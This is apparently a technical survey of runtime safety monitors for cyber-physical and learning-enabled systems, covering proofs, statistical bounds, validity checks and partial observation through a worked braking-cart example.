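# Levels of formal assurance for runtime safety monitors: proof, statistical bounds and validity checks

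## What a runtime safety monitor is and what it can guarantee

A runtime safety monitor is a component that watches another system and intervenes before that system does harm, either by blocking an action or by switching control to a simpler controller. Engineers use these monitors when they cannot show beforehand that the main controller is safe, for example because it is too complex to analyse, is updated every few weeks or is a human being. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) that road vehicles, walking robots, manipulator arms and aircraft all carry such monitors. The field is called run time assurance. Control engineers also call the monitors safety filters, and researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) use the term shields for monitors computed from a model of the environment.

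A runtime safety monitor can come with a mathematical proof that the whole system is safe, a failure rate estimated from tests, or no guarantee at all. The strength of the guarantee depends largely on what the monitor can observe and how well its designers understand the environment the system operates in.

### Propose, check, take over

The design has three parts. A capable but unverified primary controller proposes actions. This controller may be a neural network, a language model or a pilot. A runtime monitor checks each proposed action. A much simpler fallback controller can take over, and engineers have to show separately that it is safe.

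In each round, the primary controller reads the current situation and proposes an action, such as a burst of acceleration. The monitor works out which states that action could lead to by the next decision. If the fallback controller could still keep the system safe no matter which of those states it reaches, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor discards the proposal and the fallback controller acts instead. The rounds repeat, often many times a second.

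A runtime safety monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe, not whether it is a good one. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha says that a monitor should reject every command that might lead to instability and give all the others the benefit of the doubt. A monitor for a car would therefore allow bad driving as long as the car was nowhere near a wall.

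Designs differ in how the primary controller gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "unlatched" monitors, which return control as soon as the danger condition clears, from "latched" ones, which keep control until a separate release condition is met, such as a reset by a human operator. Abrupt switching can wear out the actuators (the motors and brakes that carry out commands). Some designs avoid switching by computing the permitted action closest to the one the primary controller proposed. This is smoother but usually takes more computing power.

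This design appeals to engineers because they only have to prove the monitor, the fallback controller and the switch between them correct. The proofs get no harder when the primary controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat them when it is updated. However, Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in the draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, add that the primary controller must have no other route to the actuators. The architecture guarantees nothing unless someone verifies the fallback controller, but Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, point out that many papers just assume a verified fallback and correct switching.

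### From factory upgrades to neural networks

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which did not involve machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to help companies that kept outdated control software because a faulty update could stop production. In one of their scenarios, a process improvement works in a pilot plant but never reaches the factory, because the last attempt to change the code took the whole process down and the line manager does not want to risk another. The usual protection, running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not solve this problem, because an upgrade to a minority of the copies has no effect and a buggy upgrade to the majority brings the system down.

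Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to a plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition system, standard equipment in chip making. Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) describes the article's architecture as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem.

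Sha illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose that engineers can verify a slow program, bubble sort, but not a fast and complicated one. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a quick check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore provably correct regardless of how the fast program works.

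Physical control is harder, because a wrong command to a vehicle can't be undone, and often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. So the monitor checks only whether the simple controller could still handle the state after the command. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747, with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller is supposed to stay within conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

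Learned controllers gave runtime monitors a new use because they are hard to verify before deployment. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, explain that engineers cannot verify a learning system up front, even if it happens to be safe, because they do not know its behaviour in advance and that behaviour is often partly random. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add that a learned component usually has no specification to verify it against, and that failures in such components are so easy to find that no one can expect a perfect one. Wan and colleagues note that new versions of learned components appear too quickly for engineers to re-certify the whole system each time.

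Recent work largely keeps the 1990s layout. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes real-world experiments with a Simplex design around a controller trained by imitation. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models, to keep those models out of the trusted core.

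### A cart and an obstacle

A small example illustrates the basic terms. A cart moves at 10 m/s straight towards an obstacle. Its primary controller might be a neural network trained to deliver goods quickly. Its fallback controller only applies full braking until the cart stops. The monitor makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Whatever the primary controller orders, the cart cannot accelerate at more than 2 m/s², and full braking always slows it by at least 4 m/s².

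The state is everything about the present that is needed to work out what can happen next. Here it is the distance to the obstacle and the speed. The environment model describes mathematically how the state changes in response to actions and disturbances. For the cart, it contains the laws of motion and the two limits. The limits are deliberately one-sided. For example, the model assumes that braking always slows the cart by at least 4 m/s², but it does not fix the exact rate.

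A safety property is a requirement whose every violation can be detected at some finite point in time and cannot be undone afterwards. "The cart never touches the obstacle" is a safety property because nothing the cart does later can undo a collision. "The cart eventually reaches the loading bay" is not, because a cart that is still under way may yet arrive, so a monitor could never report a failure. Adding a deadline for the arrival makes it a safety property. Hobbs and colleagues work with a narrower class, limits on the state that must hold at all times, which is sufficient for the cart.

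A system can be unsafe before it crashes. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which no driver can save even though it has not hit anything yet. The monitor therefore has to keep the system in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback controller can keep it safe from then on. Only some of the states in which the system has not crashed are recoverable, and which ones depends on both the fallback and the physics. A fallback that could also steer around the obstacle would make some additional states recoverable.

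An action is viable if it violates nothing and every state it could lead to is recoverable. For example, if a command to accelerate could produce anything from 1 to 2 m/s², the cart must still be able to stop after the worst of these.

The monitor therefore has to determine how close the cart can get to the obstacle, at its current speed, before another tenth of a second of acceleration must be blocked. The cart crashes if the monitor blocks acceleration too late, but blocking it too early makes the cart safe and slow, and the monitor then scores badly on permissiveness, which measures how many of the safe actions it allows.

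### Three kinds of guarantee

A proof is a mathematical demonstration that the safety property holds in every behaviour the environment model allows. Whoever has one for the cart may say:

> In every behaviour that the environment model allows, starting from a recoverable state, the cart never touches the obstacle.

A worst-case guarantee covers every case its assumptions allow, however unlikely. One common way to establish such a guarantee is reachability analysis, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach. *Science of Safe AI*, a 2025 workshop report, describes worst-case guarantees as strong but generally difficult to obtain, because the methods scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. The monitor architecture eases the scaling problem, because the proof can leave out the primary controller, but the proof still needs those assumptions.

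A statistical bound is an upper limit on the probability of failure, derived from samples and valid under stated sampling assumptions. It supports a sentence of this form:

> With 95% confidence, the cart hits the obstacle in at most 0.1% of runs under the conditions of the test runs.

Some bounds of this type apply to predictions instead of crashes. Conformal prediction, for example, uses past prediction errors to compute a range that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability.

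The meaning of any such bound depends on what the percentage is measured over. Wan and colleagues consider a monitor that tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits 5% of non-viable actions. The risk grows when the primary controller is a planner that keeps proposing alternatives until the monitor admits one. If ten proposals in a row are non-viable and the test errors are independent, the chance that the monitor admits at least one is 40%. With fifty proposals it is 92%. This can happen without an attack, since such planners normally retry. Wan and colleagues' solution is for the monitor to certify a whole set of actions at once, with a bound on the probability that the set contains any non-viable action. The planner can then choose any action in the set.

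A validity check is a runtime test of whether the assumptions behind a proof or a statistical bound still hold. Its sentence is more modest:

> Up to now, no measurement has contradicted the assumption that full braking slows the cart by at least 4 m/s².

If a monitor reports that no measurement today has contradicted the assumed braking performance, that alone does not show that the vehicle will avoid collisions. The report would also be true if nobody had braked hard, because no measurement could then have contradicted the assumption. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) argue in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a monitor's observations bear on safety only if a proof connects the two. They therefore derive the conditions to check from the same model they used for the safety proof, and rely on a fallback controller to react when a condition fails.

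### Computed probabilities and earned confidence

Two quite different numbers go by the name of "probability of failure", and people often confuse them.

Suppose the environment model for the cart also assumes that the brakes fail completely in one braking out of a thousand. If every run needs exactly one braking and a brake failure always means a collision, then the probability of a collision is 0.001 per run. This probability is a theorem about the model, derived without any test runs, so it belongs with the proofs. If the real brakes fail one time in fifty, the real risk is twenty times higher, even though the calculation is correct.

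Suppose instead that a team runs the real cart 3,000 times, independently and under the same conditions, and sees no collision. If the true collision rate were 0.001 per run, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5%. A higher rate would make that even less likely. The team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001, without needing a theory of how the brakes work.

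The 95% describes the testing method. If a cart's failure probability per run is 0.001 or more, at most one in twenty teams that plan 3,000 runs would see no failures and wrongly claim that the probability is below 0.001. The 95% does not mean that this cart has a 95% probability of being safe, or that 95% of its runs are safe. A probability computed from a model has a confidence level only if someone estimated the model's inputs, such as the brake failure rate, from data. An honest report then gives both the probability and the confidence level.

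### What the monitor observes and how good the model is

Which of these guarantees is available depends on how much of the state the monitor observes and how accurate the environment model is.

In their early work on Simplex, Sha and colleagues assumed that the states of the plant (the machine under control) were observable, but real sensors have errors and blind spots. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) finds that existing guarantees for the Simplex architecture assume the monitor's estimates are either exact or wrong at random. These guarantees therefore do not cover an attacker who feeds the monitor false readings.

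Hobbs and colleagues answer the second question by noting that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that significant deviations invalidate guarantees derived from the model. One remedy is to model ranges instead of exact values, as the cart's limits do, and to make the ranges wide enough to include the real values. This is sometimes impossible because part of the environment's behaviour is unknown when the system starts to learn.

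If the cart's sensors are exact and its brakes never fall below 4 m/s², engineers can prove that the monitor prevents a collision. If the distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, a proof is still possible, but the monitor has to assume the shorter distance and will block some safe actions. If engineers know only how often the brakes reach each strength, they can compute the probability of a collision. If they trust no model of the brakes but have records of several thousand runs, they can get a statistical bound on that probability for conditions like those in the records. If somebody moves the cart to a wet floor, where the brakes reach only 3 m/s², the proof is still correct for the dry floor, but its braking assumption no longer holds and the cart may well hit the obstacle. A validity check could help if it detects the change while the cart still has enough distance to stop.

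## Proofs that a monitored system stays safe

Suppose for now that the monitor receives the exact state and that the environment model is correct. The proof that a monitored system stays safe then takes only a few lines and works for any primary controller. Finding a test that the monitor can run fast enough is harder.

### The induction behind Simplex

The proof is by induction. Engineers show that the system starts in a recoverable state. They also show that if the system is in a recoverable state at one decision, it stays safe until the next decision and is again in a recoverable state at that point.

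The proof starts from any decision at which the state is recoverable. If the monitor admits the proposed action, that action is viable, so the system stays safe until the next decision and the next state is also recoverable. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback controller acts. It keeps the system safe until the next decision and could continue to do so afterwards, so the next state is again recoverable. The same reasoning applies to every later decision, so the system never violates the safety property.

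The proof makes no assumptions about how the primary controller picks its actions, so it holds even if an attacker picks them. But it would also hold for a monitor that rejects every action, so it is no evidence that the system does anything useful.

The test for a viable action must also cover the time between decisions. A fast drone could be on one side of a thin wall at one decision and on the other side at the next, and a monitor that checked only those two positions would miss the collision.

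### The cart's stopping distance

School physics is enough to derive the test for the cart. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, T the time between decisions, A the maximum acceleration and b the braking that the cart always achieves.

Braking from speed v takes at most v/b seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so the cart stops within a distance of v²/(2b). At 10 m/s with b = 4 m/s², that is 12.5 m. The cart is recoverable if d is at least v²/(2b). Hobbs and colleagues derive the same condition for a car driving towards a wall. They call the resulting set of states the viability kernel, which is the largest set within which some controller can keep the system safe.

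The worst thing the primary controller can do before the next decision is to accelerate at A the whole time. The cart then covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches the speed v + AT, from which it still has to stop. So the monitor may admit full acceleration only if

> d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

With v = 10 m/s, T = 0.1 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s², the three terms are 1.00 m, 0.01 m and 13.005 m, which add up to 14.0 m. Between 12.5 m and 14.0 m the cart can still stop, but the monitor has to block full acceleration. Most of that extra 1.5 m is the distance the cart covers before the monitor can next intervene. If the monitor decided every 0.01 s, it could allow full acceleration down to 12.65 m.

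The induction also requires that braking keeps the cart in a recoverable state. This holds because, when the cart brakes at exactly b, the distance it still needs to stop shrinks by the distance it covers, so its margin stays the same. If it brakes harder than b, the margin grows.

A monitor that applies the 14.0 m rule to every proposal is safe but stricter than necessary. If the primary controller proposes to coast, the cart needs only 1.0 m for the delay and 12.5 m to stop, so coasting is viable from 13.5 m. The monitor can allow this by using the proposed acceleration in the formula in place of A, as long as the cart never accelerates harder than commanded.

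### Reachable sets

Most systems are too complicated for a formula like the cart's, but a monitor can use reachability analysis instead. This starts from the current state and an environment model that bounds every disturbance. It computes a set containing every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. The monitor can apply it to the proposed action followed by the fallback's manoeuvre. The action is viable if none of these sets contains a forbidden state and the last one lies inside a region where the system can stay safe forever.

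Hobbs and colleagues call such a region a backup set. The simplest example is a vehicle at rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup set may consist of circles it can fly indefinitely. A spacecraft's backup set may be a set of safe orbits.

Engineers can compute a large safe region in advance, so that the monitor only has to look up whether a state lies inside it. But this computation may be intractable for systems with many state variables, and the resulting region is often much smaller than the true safe region, so the monitor blocks some safe actions. Alternatively, the monitor can predict the recovery manoeuvre during operation. It then needs only a small backup set and can adapt when the surroundings change, but each decision takes more computation, and long predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

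If the model contains no uncertainty, a single simulation of the recovery can replace the sets. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is not strictly a proof, because a simulation checks a finite number of moments and the system could become unsafe between them. They consider it good enough for most practical purposes. Engineers who want a proof can add a margin that covers the time between those moments.

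### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula h that assigns a safety margin to every state. The margin is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The monitor allows an action u in state x only if

> ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under that action. The designers can choose any increasing function α with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large but not at all when it is zero, so the system cannot leave the safe set. The requirement at zero comes from Nagumo's theorem, which engineers also use to check whether a controller keeps the system inside a proposed safe set.

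For the cart, the natural margin is the distance left over after stopping, h = d − v²/(2b). If the cart accelerates at a, this margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). With α(h) = γh, where γ is a constant, the inequality becomes

> a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With γ = 2 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the monitor allows the full acceleration of 2 m/s² at 20 m from the obstacle but none at 17.5 m. At 15 m it requires braking at 2 m/s², and at 12.5 m it requires the full 4 m/s². The cart slows gradually, whereas a switching monitor would do nothing until 14.0 m and then brake hard. A larger γ makes the monitor intervene later. At γ = 10 per second it would allow full acceleration down to 14.0 m, about the same as the switching monitor.

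This approach needs a model that predicts the effect of each command. The cart's model so far is too crude, because it bounds only the effect of full braking and doesn't cover half braking. The inequality also has to hold at every instant, but a computer keeps each command fixed for a tenth of a second, so engineers have to add a margin for the delay.

The main difficulty is finding h. If polynomials describe the system's motion, software can search for a suitable function automatically. Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high. Könighofer and colleagues discuss restricting the search to affine functions, whose graphs are flat. These are easy to compute, but they approximate the safe set so crudely that the monitor blocks far more actions than it needs to. At each decision, the monitor also has to solve a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action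 closest to the proposed one.

### Shields computed as a game

A shield comes from a game between the controller and its environment. In each round, the controller picks an action, and the environment picks the worst outcome the model allows. The controller loses if the system ever violates the safety property.

To compute a shield for the cart, engineers could divide 50 m of track into steps of 10 cm and speeds up to 20 m/s into steps of 0.1 m/s, which gives 100,000 states. A program first marks all collision states as lost. It then marks any state in which every available action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The program must eventually stop because the number of states is finite. In each remaining state, the shield allows exactly the actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

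Könighofer and colleagues call such a shield maximally permissive because it allows every action that does not lead to a future violation. No safe monitor could allow more within the finite model. But the grid makes the shield somewhat stricter than necessary, because the program has to treat a whole cell as lost if any state inside it is lost.

Shields can also enforce rules about the order and timing of events. One example in the survey is that whenever one signal rises, a second must rise within the next five time steps. A shield can replace an unsafe action after the primary controller has chosen it, or remove unsafe options beforehand so that the controller chooses only from safe ones.

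The amount of computation grows very fast with the size of the model. If the cart has seven possible accelerations, the program has to check 700,000 combinations of state and action. With a second cart on the same track, there are ten billion states. Könighofer and colleagues report long computation times and huge databases for large environments. Systems with many agents can use several smaller shields, each responsible for some of the agents. Another remedy is to analyse only the next few steps, during the time between two decisions. This method has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits only systems that can safely wait for an answer. For systems with continuous states, according to the survey, no algorithm can compute a maximally permissive monitor in general, so engineers have to simplify the system or accept a stricter monitor.

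### ModelPlex: a test derived from a proof

People can easily make mistakes when they work out a monitor's test by hand. ModelPlex (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the test from a computer-checked proof. Engineers write the controller's permitted choices and the physics as one short program with differential equations. They then use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that every run of this program is safe.

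The paper's running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the amount of water, m the maximum and ε the longest time between two decisions. The controller may drain at most one litre per second, and may fill at any rate f that keeps x from exceeding m for time ε. The safety proof is again by induction, and the theorem prover checks each step.

ModelPlex then derives a test for the real controller, which may be a completely different program. The test has to answer whether the verified model could have made the same choice in the same state. The theorem prover reduces this question to plain arithmetic:

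> −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

If a 100-litre tank holds 99.9 litres and the controller decides at least every half second, the monitor allows inflows of up to 0.2 litres per second. It replaces any higher inflow with an action that the engineers have proved safe. For the cart, the same procedure would give a test that allows full braking at any time and acceleration only if the stopping condition holds.

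Mitsch and Platzer explain that a monitor that only tests whether the tank has overflowed raises the alarm too late. Testing the property used in the induction is also too late, because once that property fails, the proof no longer covers what the controller does next. The monitor therefore has to test the controller's decision before the valve moves.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of distance rules for self-driving cars, describes how a proof done in advance and a test at runtime together establish safety. The proof shows that every state the model can reach is safe, and the test confirms that the model allows the step being taken, so the new state is safe. ModelPlex can also derive a test of whether the physics behaved as modelled.

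ModelPlex does the heavy computation before the system starts, and during operation the monitor only inserts numbers into a formula. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) notes that the procedures for deciding the arithmetic questions in this preparation can take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The computations can become infeasible in practice, and an engineer who understands the design then has to guide the prover by hand.

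### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan instead of a controller

All of these methods need a fallback, or at least a set of safe actions, that engineers have verified in advance. Some fallbacks, such as neural networks, work well in practice but are hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. Its monitor checks a specific plan from the fallback at every step, so the fallback itself need not be correct.

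In each round, the primary controller proposes one command. The fallback controller extends it to a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety. The monitor then predicts what would happen if the system executed the sequence and repeated its last command forever. If the predicted behavior is safe, the monitor stores the sequence and executes its first command. If it is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor discards the new sequence and executes the next command of the stored one.

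For the cart, a sequence could be one command to accelerate, then full braking to a standstill, and finally a command to stay stopped. At 10 m/s, the braking takes about 26 commands. If every later proposal fails the check, the cart executes the stored commands and stops in front of the obstacle.

The proof is the same induction as before, applied to the stored sequence. The first sequence is safe, and the monitor only replaces it with another safe one, so the system stays safe regardless of what the two controllers do. Mehmood and colleagues also prove a result about permissiveness. The primary controller stays in control the whole time if it proposes only commands from which a safe sequence exists, the fallback always finds such a sequence, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence. Real controllers will rarely meet all of these conditions.

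The team tested the design in two sets of simulations. In one, robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The team made the controllers unreliable by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the fallback at one point produced a plan in which two paths crossed, so the monitor used the stored plan instead. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All twelve reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units.

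The other simulations used F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which the researchers had adapted to handle many aircraft instead of two. The monitor had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Smallest distance with the networks alone | Smallest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
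|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours. The monitor intervened only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required. With fifteen aircraft, an unprogrammed traffic pattern emerged, resembling a roundabout.

On a laptop, the monitor computed reachable sets for seven robots in about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain measurements and about 2 milliseconds with disturbances. This is easily fast enough, since the robots received a new command every 0.3 seconds. The aircraft simulation ran at about 55 times real time for one aircraft, but at less than four times real time for fifteen aircraft on a single processor. In the two seconds between decisions, the monitor could therefore simulate only about seven seconds ahead, although the aircraft needed nearly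 a minute to reach the centre. A real system would need a faster simulator or several processors. The guarantee for the aircraft is also much weaker than the one for the robots, because the monitor simulated only a single future without disturbances. Computing reachable sets for the aircraft system, which has 240 state variables, is not currently feasible.

### Giving control back

In many older Simplex designs, the fallback kept control permanently after a takeover. Black-Box Simplex returns control as soon as a new proposal passes the check. Neural Simplex, a variant for neural-network controllers, waits until the fallback has brought the system far enough from danger that another takeover is not imminent. It also retrains the network after an unsafe proposal, which should make takeovers less frequent. Its developers tried it on a rover in an obstacle field and on the controller of an artificial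 pancreas.

Returning control to the network needs no new safety proof, and neither does waiting before doing so. The monitor checks every proposal, so it can return control in any recoverable state, and the inductive proof requires no assumptions about the network. Waiting only prevents control from switching between the two controllers several times a second.

### NASA's machine-checked proof

The induction is short enough to check by hand, but real systems have complications such as delays between tests. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, therefore proved the Simplex pattern for unmanned aircraft in a theorem prover called PVS. Their theorem says that the whole system stays safe if engineers can prove three statements about its parts:

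- At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's test passes or the conditions for a safe takeover hold.
- While the primary controller is in charge, the system stays safe, and if the test fails, the conditions for a safe takeover hold. This has to be true even if the longest allowed time passes between two tests.
- Once those conditions hold, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

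The theorem treats the primary controller as a black box, so engineers can reuse the theorem for any system with this structure. But to show that a particular aircraft is safe, someone still has to prove the three statements for that aircraft.

Slagel and colleagues proved that a monitored system stays safe in three simple examples. In one, an aircraft has to stay inside a circular airspace, and the fallback turns it around when it leaves an inner circle. The aircraft could pass a test just before it crosses the inner boundary and then fly on until the next test. The ring between the two circles must therefore be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can fly between tests plus twice its turning radius.

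The paper also covers returning control from the fallback, which requires a fourth statement, that the monitor's test passes again whenever the fallback hands over. A separate theorem gives conditions under which at least one run brings the system back to a state that passes the test. Other runs may never reach such a state, so the fallback could stay in charge forever.

In another example, one aircraft follows another and must brake before it gets too close. Suppose the gap can close at up to 10 m/s, the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the monitor tests every 0.1 seconds. By the same reasoning as for the cart, the follower must start braking at least 13.5 m before it reaches the minimum spacing. The formula printed in the draft gives 12.48 m, and an even shorter distance if the monitor tests less often, which cannot be right. It is probably a misprint, but an engineer who copied it would build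 an unsafe monitor. The machine-checked proof covers only the formula in the prover, not the printed one.

### What the proofs leave out

Every proof in this section assumes that the monitor receives correct measurements. If a sensor overstates the cart's distance by half a metre, the monitor allows full acceleration for half a metre longer than it should.

The proofs also assume that the monitor is always on time. If it misses a single decision while the cart is accelerating, the cart accelerates for 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 and needs 15.6 m to stop. A cart that started exactly the required 14.0 m from the obstacle would hit it.

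Errors in the model can be worse. On the wet floor, where the brakes reach only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the same cart would hit the obstacle at 5.1 m/s even if the monitor worked perfectly. Platzer gives the example of a proof about a bouncing ball. Renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" does not make any car safer, although the theorem prover still accepts the proof.

The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. They required the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They could not express deadlines in their verification tool, so they proved that if the monitor's software registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. This property is not a safety property because it has no deadline, and it concerns the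 software's internal record rather than the robot's wheels.

Even the original requirement would not prevent every collision. Even with no delay, the cart's brakes can stop it within 5 cm only from speeds below about 0.63 m/s. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. But Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping is not always safe, for example if the robot comes to rest near a hazard.

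The proofs use exact real numbers, but a program that runs the verified test has to round them, and a rounding error could make the monitor admit an action that the exact formula forbids. Platzer describes a tool called VeriPhy that addresses this problem by translating ModelPlex tests into machine code and proving each step of the translation correct. The theorem prover, KeYmaera X, could also contain errors, but fewer than 2,000 lines of it have to be correct, not counting the external programs it uses for arithmetic. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a separate, verified program that checks the prover's results.

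Few projects go that far. Benjumea and colleagues proved that their override replaces every movement command with a stop when the monitor requires one, but only for a simplified model of the program. The robot runs a Python version on an unverified operating system.

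## Guarantees when the monitor sees only part of the state

When sensor readings are inexact or incomplete, engineers can still prove safety if they know how large the errors can get. The monitor then tracks every state the system could be in and allows an action only if it is viable in all of them. But sometimes the readings carry so little information that no monitor can be both safe and useful.

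### All states that fit the readings

Suppose the cart's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 m and its speedometer by up to 0.3 m/s. If the speedometer shows 10 m/s, the cart may really be moving at 10.3 m/s. At that speed, a tenth of a second of full acceleration followed by full braking takes

> 10.3 × 0.1 + 0.01 + 10.5²/8 ≈ 14.8 m

instead of 14.0 m. The obstacle could also be half a metre closer than the sensor shows, so the monitor may admit full acceleration only at a measured distance of at least 15.3 m. A perfect speedometer would save about 0.8 m of the extra 1.3 m, and a perfect distance sensor only 0.5 m.

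The proof from the previous section needs one more step. As long as the errors stay within their bounds, the true state is among the states the monitor considers. An action that is viable in all of them is therefore viable in the true state, whichever it is, and the rest of the induction is unchanged.

The fallback controller must also work under the same uncertainty. This is easy for the cart, because it can brake fully without measuring distance or speed. A fallback that steers around the obstacle would need the obstacle's position, so engineers would have to prove it safe with inexact readings too.

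The monitor can often narrow down the possible states by combining successive readings. If the distance sensor shows 20.0 m, the true distance is between 19.5 and 20.5 m. The cart then coasts for a tenth of a second at a constant speed between 9.7 and 10.3 m/s, so the distance is now between 18.47 and 19.53 m. If the sensor now shows 18.7 m, that reading alone allows 18.2 to 19.2 m. Only distances from 18.47 to 19.2 m fit both readings, so the monitor can rule out the closest 27 cm of the range allowed by the second reading.

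Wan and colleagues trace this method, called set-membership estimation, to a 1971 paper by Bertsekas and Rhodes. They also show that ruling out possible states can add admissible actions but never remove them, so better sensors in this design let the system do more without making it safer.

Many sensors have no hard limit on their errors, so a monitor that relies on them can only compute a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The safety guarantee is no stronger than that probability. Wan and colleagues warn against the common mistake of assuming that several 95% intervals are all correct together with 95% probability. If a monitor estimates 13 quantities, each with a 95% interval, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 intervals are correct is only 51%.

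### ModelPlex with inexact readings

Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex, the method that derives a monitor's test from a safety proof, to systems with inexact sensors. Engineers prove in advance that the controller makes only choices that are safe for every true value the sensor reading allows. The monitor checks whether the physics still matches the model, and this check passes if at least one possible true value explains the readings. Requiring every possible value to fit would cause constant false alarms, since most of those values are not the true one.

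The monitor checks whether, according to the model, some value within the error range of one reading could lead to a value within the error range of the next. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if this test passes and the controller meets its stricter requirement, the property used in the induction still holds for the true state. They treat inexact actuators similarly. If the wheels slip, for example, the monitor checks whether slip within the assumed limits could explain the measured speed.

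Their main example is an aircraft that can fly straight or circle to avoid another aircraft. The model assumes that the other aircraft flies at a constant speed, which the first aircraft measures with an error of up to 0.1 units. The first aircraft may choose a manoeuvre only if it is safe at every speed within the error range. Two readings of the same constant speed can differ by at most 0.2 units, so a larger difference shows that the model is wrong, perhaps because the other aircraft is accelerating.

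A test that compares only neighbouring readings can miss a slow drift. Suppose the cart coasts at exactly 10 m/s according to the model, so it should cover 1.0 m between readings. The distance sensor, which can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, shows 20.0, 18.5, 17.0 and 15.5 m. Each drop is half a metre too large, but sensor errors could explain any one of them. For example, the first reading could be 0.25 m too high and the second 0.25 m too low. But to explain the next drop in the same way, the second reading would have to be too high.

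Over n steps that all pass this test, the true value can drift from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1), where Δ is the largest sensor error. For the cart, that is 11 m after one second. The monitor may therefore detect very late that the model is wrong, though this does not necessarily put the cart in danger, because the controller starts from a fresh reading each time.

Mitsch and Platzer solve this problem with an estimator that carries the range of possible true values forward from step to step. It stores only the two ends of the range, not the whole history. In the cart example, the range shrinks from 19.5–20.5 m to 18.5–19.0 m and then to exactly 17.5 m. The model then predicts 16.5 m, but the true value can be at most 16.0 m according to the last reading. No true value fits all four readings, so the monitor raises the alarm.

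As in the original ModelPlex, the theorem prover reduces the test to plain arithmetic in advance, but the resulting formulas can be long. The test for an obstacle-avoiding robot had almost 11,000 arithmetic and logical operators because the program that simplifies it reached a two-minute time limit.

The guarantee assumes that no sensor ever exceeds its error bound. A broken sensor or an attacker can violate this assumption. Mitsch and Platzer leave detecting faulty sensors to separate software that compares several sensors. They also leave it to others to design a controller that meets the stricter requirement.

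### Shields for hidden states

The shields in the previous section require the exact state. Researchers model systems with hidden states as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). A POMDP lists which states each action can lead to and which observations each state can produce, with their probabilities.

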